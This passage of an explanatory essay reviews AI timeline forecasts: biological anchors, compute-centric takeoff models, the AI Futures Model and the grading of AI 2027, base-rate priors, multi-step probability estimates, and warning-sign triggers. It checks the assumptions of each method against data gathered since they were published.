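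These forecasts estimated how fast a computer must run to match a brain. They left out training, which means adjusting a network's parameters, or internal numbers, until it performs well. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. In an earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take tens or hundreds of years on the medium-sized computers that run it.

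### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy circulated the model that most later work of this kind builds on. She warned readers that she had focused on the framework and that the numbers were still changing.

Her main estimates start from the brain. Suppose a human-level system performs 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second it runs. At about 10 FLOP per parameter, it would have 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. The computation needed to train it is then

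C = F × H × K × P

The computing power needed for training, in FLOP, is C = F × H × K × P. F is the FLOP the system uses per second of running, and P is its number of parameters. K × P is the number of training examples a network of that size needs, estimated from experience with smaller networks. H, the effective horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. F × P is 10³¹. If K is 10 and feedback arrives after one second, C is 10³². If feedback takes a day, C is 86,400 times larger.

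Nobody knows the right horizon, or whether the brain is the right comparison, so Cotra used six anchors. Three use the formula above with short, medium and long horizons, and their median requirements are about 10³², 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP. The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, and its median is about 10²⁸ FLOP. The evolution anchor is based on the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, which is more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. The genome anchor ties the number of parameters to the amount of information in human DNA. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, explains most of these anchors.

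Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90 percent, including only 5 percent for the lifetime anchor. She reserved the other 10 percent for the possibility that all six were far too low. The median of the combined distribution was about 10³⁵ FLOP, some twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than the roughly 10²³ FLOP GPT-3 had used.

Three things could help them cover it. In year Y, a developer can afford to train the system if

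R ≤ s(Y) × h(Y) × a(Y)

where R is the requirement with 2020 algorithms, s is the money a developer will spend on one training run, h is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and a is the gain from better algorithms. The right-hand side is the "effective compute" of the largest affordable run. As Epoch AI explains the idea, a better algorithm reaches the same level of performance with less computation. If it needs only a third as much, each FLOP counts as three.

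According to a summary posted with *Draft report on AI timelines*, the report assumes that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, or about 32 percent growth a year, and can improve by at most a factor of two million by 2100. It also assumes that algorithms improve by 26 to 41 percent a year, so the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years. Cotra capped the total algorithmic gain at between one and five orders of magnitude. Her probability of transformative AI by year Y is the share of the distribution for R that lies below that year's effective compute. Her median date was around 2050.

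Cotra had little evidence for her estimate of how quickly algorithms improve. In a passage that Alexander (2026) quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she says that she spent less time on it than on any of the model's other main components. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image-recognition programs. By 2019, the best program needed about 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but cannot yet measure how efficiently they train a transformative system. Such a system might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

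### Letting AI speed up AI research

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 that keeps Cotra's comparison of required and available compute but lets AI increase the amount available. According to Open Philanthropy, the model assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods, and it treats every algorithmic advance as a gain in effective compute.

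In the model, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can automate, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI then does some of the research on chips and algorithms alongside human researchers. The extra research raises effective compute, so the next system can automate more. Investors also spend much more once AI can do a substantial share of the work.

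The loop's speed depends heavily on the gap in effective compute between partial and full automation. Davidson's central estimate was that two orders of magnitude more effective compute would take AI from 1 percent of tasks to 20 percent, and four more would take it to 100 percent. He set the requirement for full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. In his model, each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so if effort grows 2.4 times in a year, efficiency roughly triples (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

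With Davidson's own settings, the model gives a date of about 2040. Alexander puts the medians at 2043 for Davidson and 2053 for Cotra, so modelling the loop brought the date forward by about ten years. The date refers to capability rather than adoption, since a task counts as automatable if organisations could profitably adapt their work to AI within a year, whether or not they do so. In the model, a newly trained system starts contributing to research immediately, which probably makes the loop run too fast.

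Epoch AI has built two related models. GATE, like Davidson's model, bases its compute requirement on biological anchors, divides research into tasks and has AI take them over gradually. With its median settings, it gives a date of 2034. Davidson does not claim that his model describes well what would happen after AI had taken over AI research entirely, and Epoch AI does not claim this for GATE. Epoch AI's other model, the Direct Approach, uses the same three sources of supply as Cotra's but derives the compute requirement from how language models improve as they grow.

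### Five years of data on the inputs

None of these dates has arrived, but the growth rates behind them can already be checked. Alexander checks them with help from John Crox, who used Epoch AI's measurements to write a report card on Davidson's model. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Spending and chip prices were close to their assumptions. Neither model allowed for training runs getting longer, but the largest error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200 percent a year instead of the assumed 30 percent. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth.

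Cotra's adjustment to the image-recognition study explains only part of why she underestimated algorithmic progress. The study's rate, a halving every 16 months, is an improvement of about 68 percent a year, so her estimate would have been far too low even if she had used that rate unchanged. Alexander thinks the rate was low because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the improvements. Later research found that measured rates of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

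The figure of 3.6 needs some caution, because Alexander also gives it as the actual growth in physical computation, before any gain from algorithms. Crox puts the total growth built into Davidson's model at about 2.5 times a year and the actual growth at about 12 times. On Crox's figures, Davidson assumed that physical computation would roughly double each year, when it actually grew four to five times. The errors in hardware and in algorithms would then be about equally large, so algorithms were probably not the main problem for Davidson, though they may have been for Cotra.

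Small differences in growth rate matter a great deal over twelve orders of magnitude. The table starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and holds each of Alexander's rates constant.

| Requirement | Reached at 3.6 times a year | Reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor, 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon, 10³² | 2036 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon, 10³⁴ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Combined median, 10³⁵ | 2042 | 2032 |
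| Long horizon, 10³⁷ | 2045 | 2034 |

The combined median would take about 22 years to reach at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Cotra's date was later than 2042 because growth in her model slows as spending and algorithms approach their limits. Real growth may slow too. Reaching 10³⁵ by 2032 would require a training run of roughly 3 × 10²⁹ physical FLOP. Crox expects energy to become a constraint at about 10²⁹ FLOP, and chip production and data at about 10³⁰.

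The data on inputs are little help in judging whether the requirement was right. If the faster rate is correct, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median around 2025 without producing AGI. That is evidence against the anchor, but Cotra had given it a weight of only 5 percent. Effective compute has not yet reached the medians of the other anchors. Alexander argues that METR's time-horizon measurements also rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people far longer than a few seconds. That inference is doubtful because METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person, whereas Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a small change during training.

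Crox's recalculation shows how much the forecast date still depends on the computing requirement. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but the faster growth rates alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox reached 2030 by also cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, placed those systems at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and used Davidson's gap to calculate how much more computing power full automation would need. He admits that the 2.5 percent is hard to support with data, and that a true figure of 0.25 or 15 percent would change the result substantially.

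Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress, a trend extrapolation, is the part of biological anchors that has clearly failed. The structural part, which estimates from the brain how much computing power AGI needs, remains untested. Alexander calls her date in the 2050s implausibly late, but he bases this on other forecasts, most of which now run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

The revised growth rate for algorithms is also less certain than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, which imply that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, but they don't all measure the same thing. One compares the training computation needed to reach a set level of performance, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one starts from the prices of AI models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware.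 The rate may also depend on the supply of chips. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that researchers needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate the biggest algorithmic advances. If so, a shortage of chips would also slow algorithmic progress, and a model that projects chips and algorithms separately would leave out this effect. This dependence would also weaken the loop in Davidson's model, because AI researchers without more chips could make only limited progress.

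### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that would make calculations about the current one irrelevant. By analogy, people could build aeroplanes in 1920 but not in 1900, and more engine power alone doesn't explain the difference. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that the method doesn't assume modern deep learning will produce transformative AI and allows for changes of approach.

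Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's prediction of a new approach has not come true yet. Progress since 2020 has come mainly from larger data centres and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. AGI could therefore arrive early either because current methods worked quickly or because someone replaced them. Alexander considers this reasoning basically sound, though he thinks current methods are the ones that have worked quickly.

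A critic replying to Alexander thinks he dismisses the new-approach argument too easily. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models do more computation while answering a question (test-time compute). The critic estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, much of the recent progress came from something Cotra's model does not count. Alexander thinks the change is real but too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude, and another participant added that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

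Neither side had said in advance what would count as a new approach, so the data can't show who won. The critic is right that a model that counts only training computation will underestimate capability if developers can also improve results by using more computation on each answer (test-time compute). But this omission will matter less for forecasts of the 2030s if developers have already made most of the easy gains from test-time compute.

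The same critic objects to averaging the anchors. Averaging helps when several imperfect methods estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent. If a calculation has five inputs, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result will typically be off by a factor of about five. If all five errors point the same way, it will be off by a factor of 32. Alexander acknowledges that the smaller errors in biological anchors did point the same way as the large one. The critic adds that nematode worms account for more than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution anchor, and takes this as a sign that the method for choosing anchors was unsound. Alexander had already pointed out that removing every anchor except the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The critic answers that if the method could produce the worm calculation, the remaining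 anchors are doubtful too. Alexander's point doesn't show that the brain anchor is right.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue. If it continues long enough, developers will reach almost any computing requirement. Alexander replied that every forecast assumes some conditions, and that the model is still useful for calculating when the requirement will be met. But Nostalgebraist had also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition. This criticism was more important, because the model's predicted date turned out to depend heavily on that forecast.

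Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closest to identifying the problem beforehand. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the growth of important inputs. Cotra gave less than a 10 percent chance to AGI arriving by the date that is now the median forecast. If she had allowed annual growth in effective compute to be anywhere from 2.5 to 12 times, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken between 11 and 30 years, and she would have given early dates much more weight.

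Some readers suspect that social pressure influenced the result, and that a modeller who had reached a shocking date would have found reasons to adjust the inputs. When Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to new events. Another forecaster recalls adjusting her spreadsheet to match his own beliefs at the time and getting a median of around 2030. The model's structure thus allowed dates twenty years apart, so the published date reflected Cotra's judgement as much as the biology. This doesn't show that pressure affected her, since she was open about her weak inputs and had few studies of algorithmic progress to choose from.

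### Replacing the brain with test results

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The group tries to avoid the brain comparison in its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, by estimating the computing requirement from the performance of existing AI systems. The model's first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI developer's entire coding staff.

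The modellers start with METR's time horizons and work out how the horizon has grown with effective compute. They extend that relationship to the horizon they think an Automated Coder would need, which gives its requirement. Below that level, the share of coding work that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. Faster coding lets researchers run more experiments, but the supply of chips limits how many. The model combines the number of experiments with "research taste", or skill in choosing what to try, to get total research effort. In a simplified form,

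dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R and E = C × S

S is the efficiency of the algorithms, R is research effort, C is the physical computation used for training, and E is effective compute. The number β measures how much harder improvements become to find. If β is above zero and research effort stays constant, the growth rate of S falls over time. The model behind AI 2027 had left out this slowdown, so in that model, if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast indefinitely.

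With median settings, the earlier model had predicted AI that could outperform a developer's best coders by January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how time horizons grew. The new one gives December 2031 for the same milestone. The group breaks down the larger difference, of about five years, roughly as follows:

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
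| New estimates for the settings, mainly those for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Computing power limits the number of experiments | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the five-year revision came from time horizons growing more slowly than the group had expected. Most of the rest came from changes to the model, including the correction of a programming error. Such a large revision on so little new evidence suggests that dates from this kind of model are uncertain by at least several years, even if every measurement is accurate. The group's members had partly allowed for this, and two of them moved their own dates by only about two years. Eli Lifland's median for the earlier milestone was 2030, later than the old model's, and he then put the Automated Coder, a slightly different milestone, in mid-2032. Daniel Kokotajlo went from 2028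 to 2030.

The requirement is still largely a judgement. METR had measured horizons of hours, but the modellers had to decide how long a horizon would be enough to replace a coding staff. Lifland estimated around 130 years of human work, which allows for the difference between tidy test tasks and real projects. Kokotajlo chose a lower figure, and one reviewer thought that even three years would be more than enough. The forecast date also depends on the shape of the trend. Under Kokotajlo's settings, each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, and an Automated Coder arrives in 2029. If the doubling time stays constant, the date becomes 2034, or 2030 if it stays at the four months typical of recent systems.

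In January 2026 the group corrected a mistake in its published comparison, which moved the new model's dates slightly later. Soon afterwards, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, a year earlier than in December, while Lifland's remained in the early 2030s.

### Grading AI 2027

Early in 2026 the group also graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, it calculated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Its preferred average across categories was about 65 percent. At that pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at almost everything) would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. Because the group expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, its adjusted estimate is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

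Most of the descriptive predictions held up better. AI agents that could order a meal or book a trip appeared in 2025 but struggled to attract users, and coding agents spread much faster. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group judges that the real lead was two months at most. The group acknowledges that some of the successful predictions were easy because they described things that were already true when it published.

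The group deserves credit for making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, but it graded them itself, and the result depends on the averaging method. If each of the 15 numerical predictions counts equally, the mean is 75 percent and the median 84. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the higher averages imply that those predictions came closer to schedule than the others. The group prefers the lower figure because it thinks most of the uncertainty about AI timelines is about how capable an AI system will be with a given amount of computing power.

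## Forecasts from base rates, preconditions and warning signs

Some forecasters give little or no weight to the recent pace of AI progress. They start from a base rate, such as how often ambitious research succeeds, or from a list of everything that has to happen before transformative AI can arrive. Others name in advance the few developments that should change a forecast, so they have less news to react to.

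### Counting years of failure

In 2021, Tom Davidson published a forecast of AGI for Open Philanthropy, which he made without considering what AI systems can do. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how many researchers the field has, how much computing power it uses, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign to AGI by 2036.

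The oldest method for such forecasts is the rule of succession. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days, and answered (N + 1)/(N + 2). By the same reasoning, after 64 years without AGI, the chance of success is 1 in 66 in the next year and about 20 percent within 16 years. Davidson rejects this forecast because the rule would also have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten. Merely counting in months instead of years would raise the figure for the first ten years to 99 percent.

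His "semi-informative prior" replaces Laplace's 50 percent with a first-trial probability p, chosen from history. In the simplest version, after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(1/p + n)

and the chance of success somewhere in the next k trials is

k/(1/p + n + k − 1)

With p at 1/300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, this gives 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or 4.2 percent. Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, but varying it within the range Davidson considers reasonable changes the result by less than one percentage point.

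The choice of p matters much more. Davidson's most relevant comparison is with scientific fields that set out to do something ambitious. He lists 11 that succeeded, after a median of 75 years, and lowers the rate because the list leaves out the failures. He settles on 1/300, which implies a 25 percent chance of AGI in the first century of research. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, and technologies that transform work are so rare that p should probably be below 1/130. Davidson calls all these arguments weak and thinks people could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for p, from 1/1000 to 1/100, gives a 1.5 to 9 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

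The decades of failure lower the forecast only slightly. With p at 1/300 and no failures, the chance of AGI over 16 years would be 5.1 percent, and 64 years without AGI lower it by less than one percentage point. Someone who thinks the chance is far below 4 percent therefore can't justify that view by pointing to those failures. They would have to believe that AGI was likely to take many centuries even before counting the failures.

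### What counts as a trial

Counting calendar years treats 1960 and 2020 alike, although far more people were working on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore tries another definition, in which a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing by 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research since 1930, gets the same answer as before. Judging by published papers, AI research grew by about 11 percent a year. At that rate, the first 64 years are worth about 159 years of typical research, and the next 16 are worth about 40. The additional failures lower the estimate, but the additional chances raise it by more:

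40/(300 + 159 + 39) ≈ 8 percent

Davidson also defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the computation used for the largest training run. To relate research to computation, he assumes that one doubling of research effort is worth about five doublings of computation, an estimate he derives from the same study of image recognition that Cotra used. This version gives a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive run costs $100 million by then, and 13 percent if it costs $100 billion. Other versions, which borrow from biological anchors, give higher figures, and he settles on 15 percent.

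| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1 percent more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1 percent more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts the count in 2000, roughly when developers could first afford as much computing power as a brain has. Anyone who thinks earlier attempts were hopeless would exclude those failures, which raises the estimated chance of success now.

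Davidson weights the three definitions equally, assigns a 10 percent probability to AGI being impossible, and then shifts weight away from the versions that had made AGI likely before 2020. This gives a probability of AGI of about 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. For 2036, more cautious settings give 1 percent and more aggressive ones give 18 percent. He chose the weights by intuition, so this range reflects his own doubts about the inputs, not a statistical margin of error.

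In the calendar version, if nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 will be 10/379, or 2.6 percent. This forecast falls with each year that passes without AGI, so it has been falling over the same years in which Metaculus users moved their median date much earlier. Davidson expected this decline, and calculated in the Open Philanthropy report that his central estimate would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

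In the version of Davidson's model that counts computation, the $100 million scenario has the largest training run growing about 2,000-fold in 16 years. At the four- to five-fold yearly growth that Crox found in Epoch AI's data, that would take about five years. If such growth continued until runs reached 10³⁰ FLOP, near the limit Crox expects chips and data to impose, Davidson's central settings would give a roughly 5 percent chance of AGI in the decade after 2026. Faster growth moves some of the probability into years that have already passed without AGI.

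Davidson didn't test the method on other technologies in the report. He proposed taking a list of things that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking whether the method would have given well-calibrated probabilities, but he left this for future research. The outcome in 2036 won't be much of a test either, because forecasts of 1, 8 and 18 percent will all look reasonable if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

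Davidson offers his figure as a starting point that forecasters should adjust using evidence about what AI can do. He says the method is less useful when people can measure a project's progress, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. Such measurements have improved a good deal for AI since 2021. His method excludes evidence from demonstrations by design, so his forecast would be the same whether or not AI systems could write software. It is therefore a poor final estimate, but a useful check for someone who would otherwise start from 0.1 or 90 percent.

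### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Davidson also considered the possibility that AGI requires several separate achievements. Splitting it into 100 independent parts raised his calendar-year estimate from 4.2 to 6.9 percent. He held the chance of success within a century constant, so making early success less likely moved probability into later decades. He made no assumption about how many parts researchers had already finished.

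Estimating the probability of each step separately can give a much lower forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10 and 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at a drug company, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in semiconductor physics.

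Their definition requires that by 2043 AI be doing nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at large scale and for no more than $25 an hour. An AI that could match any scientist but cost thousands of dollars an hour would not qualify.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
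| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry massively expands production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
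| All ten | 0.4% |

The multiplication is correct, and the product is 0.3996 percent. The three steps on cost, robots and production account for most of the reduction, with a combined probability of 4.4 percent. If all three were certain, the product would be 9 percent.

The main objection to this type of forecast is that the steps may not be separate hurdles. The correct formula for several events all happening is

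P(all) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

If transformative AI requires ten steps and each has a 60 percent chance of success, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.6 percent. This is correct only if each 60 percent assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If success at the first step makes each of the others 90 percent likely, because the same breakthrough helps with all of them, the result is 23 percent. The probability is also higher if developers can bypass a step, since the product counts only the futures in which every step succeeds.

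Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both problems. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result, but reply that they described the steps generally enough to cover many routes to AGI. They also say that their probabilities are properly conditional. For example, they expect industry to build chip factories and power plants much faster if AGI is close, and they raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation for the same reason. They invite readers to substitute their own numbers, and predict that few will get above 10 percent.

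A much higher estimate is less difficult to reach than the paper suggests. If algorithms and learning are each given an 80 percent chance, cost 60 percent, robots and production 70 percent each, and avoiding derailment a combined 60 percent instead of 38, the product is 11 percent, almost 30 times the paper's estimate. None of these figures is absurd. Small differences of opinion about each step compound, so the final figure is much less certain than any of its inputs.

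### Checking the steps

For the algorithms, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders look at four tasks that AI had not mastered by 2023: walking, simulating a worm with 302 neurons, driving and reading medical scans. They list 31 predictions about self-driving cars, the earliest from 1940, and judge 27 too optimistic and the other four unresolved. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Seven years later there was a global shortage of radiologists. These cases are good evidence that impressive demonstrations can come long before reliable products. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose tasks that were still unsolved, so their sample can't show how often AI progress has been faster than expected.

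The second step is about learning speed. People need 20 to 30 years of practice to master complex jobs, and much of that practice has to happen in sequence. An AI chef that improves its recipe after each soufflé can't bake a hundred in succession any faster than a person can. Developers could get around this with simulations, recordings of human work, or many copies learning at once and sharing what they learn. The 40 percent estimate for this step looks low, though, because the first step already required a general AI that could learn many jobs without decades of engineering for each. Such an AI would already have overcome much of the problem of learning speed.

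The cost step has the lowest probability and the most explicit calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times the figure Cotra used. They treat a real neuron as about a thousand times more complex than an artificial one, and assume that it computes constantly instead of only when it fires. They estimate that one dollar an hour paid for about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 2023, so an AI that needed as much computation as a brain would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour to run.

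"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" doesn't assume that AGI must match the brain, and instead spreads the computation it might need evenly over ten bands, from 10¹⁶ FLOP per second or less to 10²⁵ or more, each with a 10 percent chance. It gives chips a 98 percent chance of at least a tenfold improvement in computation per dollar by 2043, and a 48 percent chance of a hundredfold improvement. Together, these estimates give a 16 percent chance that AGI will run for less than $25 an hour. The bands are so wide that several combinations of computing requirement and chip improvement cost almost exactly $25 an hour, and the 16 percent counts these as failures. That is defensible, because the $25 also has to pay for training and a robot body, but counting them as successes would raise the figure to about 25 percent.

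The result depends even more on the estimate of how much computation the brain performs. If AGI needed only Cotra's 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a tenfold improvement in chips would bring the cost down to $2.50 an hour. The cost step would then have a probability of 98 percent, and the final answer would rise from 0.4 to 2.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set out to correct biological anchors, but their forecast also depends on the brain's computation, which is the least certain number in biological anchors.

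Later evidence suggests that 16 percent is too low. They thought a 100,000-fold fall in cost would most plausibly come from chips providing one or two factors of ten and more efficient AI providing the other three or four. The estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imply that efficiency gains halve the cost every six to eight months. At that rate, three or four factors of ten would take five to nine years, well within the deadline. However, those estimates cover things that AI can already do, and the first AGI may be far less efficient than later versions.

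The production step is closely tied to cost. About three-fifths of the 16 percent estimate for cost comes from the band in which AGI needs no more than 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which about ten of the best chips of 2023 could supply. If AGI is cheap because it needs so little computation, the world will need far fewer chips, and the 46 percent estimate for production looks pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider the amount of hardware needed their largest uncertainty in this step. They think manufacturers could easily make another 100,000 silicon wafers, the discs that chips are cut from, but could hardly make another billion.

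Robots are in the table because the definition includes physical work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give them a probability of 60 percent because robots still struggle with basic tasks after decades of research, but are improving and would probably improve faster with AGI's help. Davidson's definition covers only cognitive work and doesn't require mass deployment. Leaving out both robots and mass production to match it raises the product to 1.4 percent.

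The last five steps concern interruptions. The 95 percent for depressions, for example, is based on an assumed rate of one severe depression every 200 years and an even chance that it would delay AGI beyond 2043. A delay matters mainly if AGI would otherwise have arrived shortly before 2043, so a forecaster who expects it around 2030 should use a smaller risk. The table has no separate entry for AI speeding up its own development, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this in some other steps.

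Their forecast can't be settled until 2043, unless AGI arrives first. They expected "stunning advancements" in the meantime and considered transformative AGI rather likely by 2100, so impressive AI systems in 2026 don't refute their forecast. The cost of running such systems will be stronger evidence. A probability below 1 percent seems too confident, given how much it depends on the brain estimate and on overlapping steps. They still make a good case that AI that does nearly all human work cheaply could come well after AI that matches human thinking.

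### Warning signs and triggers

A precondition is something that AGI requires, while a warning sign is something observers can expect to see before it arrives. Cheap robots, for example, are a precondition for automating physical work but a poor warning sign for AGI, because AGI might come first and help engineers build them. Davidson points out that some projects give plenty of warning, such as establishing a large civilisation on Mars, which would take years of visible preparation. It is less clear that AGI would give as much warning.

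Bayes' rule gives the value of a sign:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if AGI is near) / (chance of the sign if it is not)

Suppose a forecaster starts at Davidson's 8 percent and sees a sign that is three times as likely to appear if AGI is near as if it is not. The probability rises to 21 percent. A second sign of the same strength raises it to 44 percent, but only if it is independent of the first. If both come from the same new AI model and nearly always appear together, the second adds almost nothing. Treating related signs as independent therefore makes AGI look too close, whereas making the same mistake with related steps makes it look too unlikely.

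In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments agree on triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without human help, or AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Either should lead planners to revise any assumption that AGI is far off. Sarma and colleagues consider the research trigger the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and it is well chosen given the feedback loop in Davidson's later model.

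Both examples need more detail to be applied consistently. The trigger for multi-week projects doesn't specify a success rate, and an AI that finishes half of its projects is very different from one that finishes 99 percent. "More than 50 percent of AI research" could refer to tasks, working hours or useful results, so a company whose AI writes most of the code while people choose the experiments could report a figure above or below 50 percent. The leading developers also hold most of the data and may not want to publish it, so Sarma and colleagues propose standard measures that companies could share if governments and industry needed to coordinate.

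They also recommend that governments base security measures on what AI systems can do, base workforce policy on observed changes in jobs and productivity, and keep investing in innovation whatever the forecast. This is a sensible way to plan without agreeing on a date for AGI, but it doesn't produce a forecast that anyone can score.

To do that, a list would also have to state what follows if a sign fails to appear. Let s be the chance that it appears by a set date, P₁ the probability of AGI if it does, and P₀ the probability if it doesn't. Today's probability must then be

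P = s × P₁ + (1 − s) × P₀

Suppose a forecaster puts AGI by 2040 at 20 percent and thinks a certain sign has a 40 percent chance of appearing by 2029. If its appearance would raise the forecast to 40 percent, its absence must lower the forecast to about 7 percent. It would be inconsistent to raise the forecast if the sign appears but leave it unchanged if it doesn't. RAND's two examples have no deadline, so their absence never counts as evidence on any given date. The Keys to the White House have faults, but they do have a fixed threshold and a deadline, the election date.

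The blogger Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, makes a similar complaint about AI forecasts in general, which rarely specify what result would make their authors abandon the method. As an alternative, Runchey suggests a formula that the physicist Didier Sornette developed to detect financial bubbles. Applied to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its main part is

H(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m

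where t_c is the date of an expected break in the trend. If m is 1, the horizon grows at a steady exponential rate. If m is between 0 and 1, growth gets faster and faster as t_c approaches, and the full formula also predicts pauses and spurts that come closer and closer together. A forecaster who used it would be wrong if m fell outside that range, if the pattern of pauses was missing, or if the date passed without a break.

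Runchey has not fitted the formula, and concedes that METR has too few data points to estimate the formula's seven unknown numbers reliably. Runchey also suggests trying several measures of AI progress and keeping those that give a sensible fit, which risks overfitting in the same way as choosing 13 keys from 200 questions. The post does include a dated commitment, which RAND's triggers lack. If a competent analyst fits the formula to METR's data within twelve months and finds m outside the range, or no significant pattern of pauses, Runchey promises to drop the hypothesis for that measure and say so publicly.

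## Macroeconomic tests for AI-driven growth

If AI transforms the economy, the change should eventually appear in national statistics such as output, productivity and capital's share of income. Economists can predict how these figures should move and then check them every year. The best-known tests of this kind come from *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which the economist William Nordhaus first circulated in 2015.

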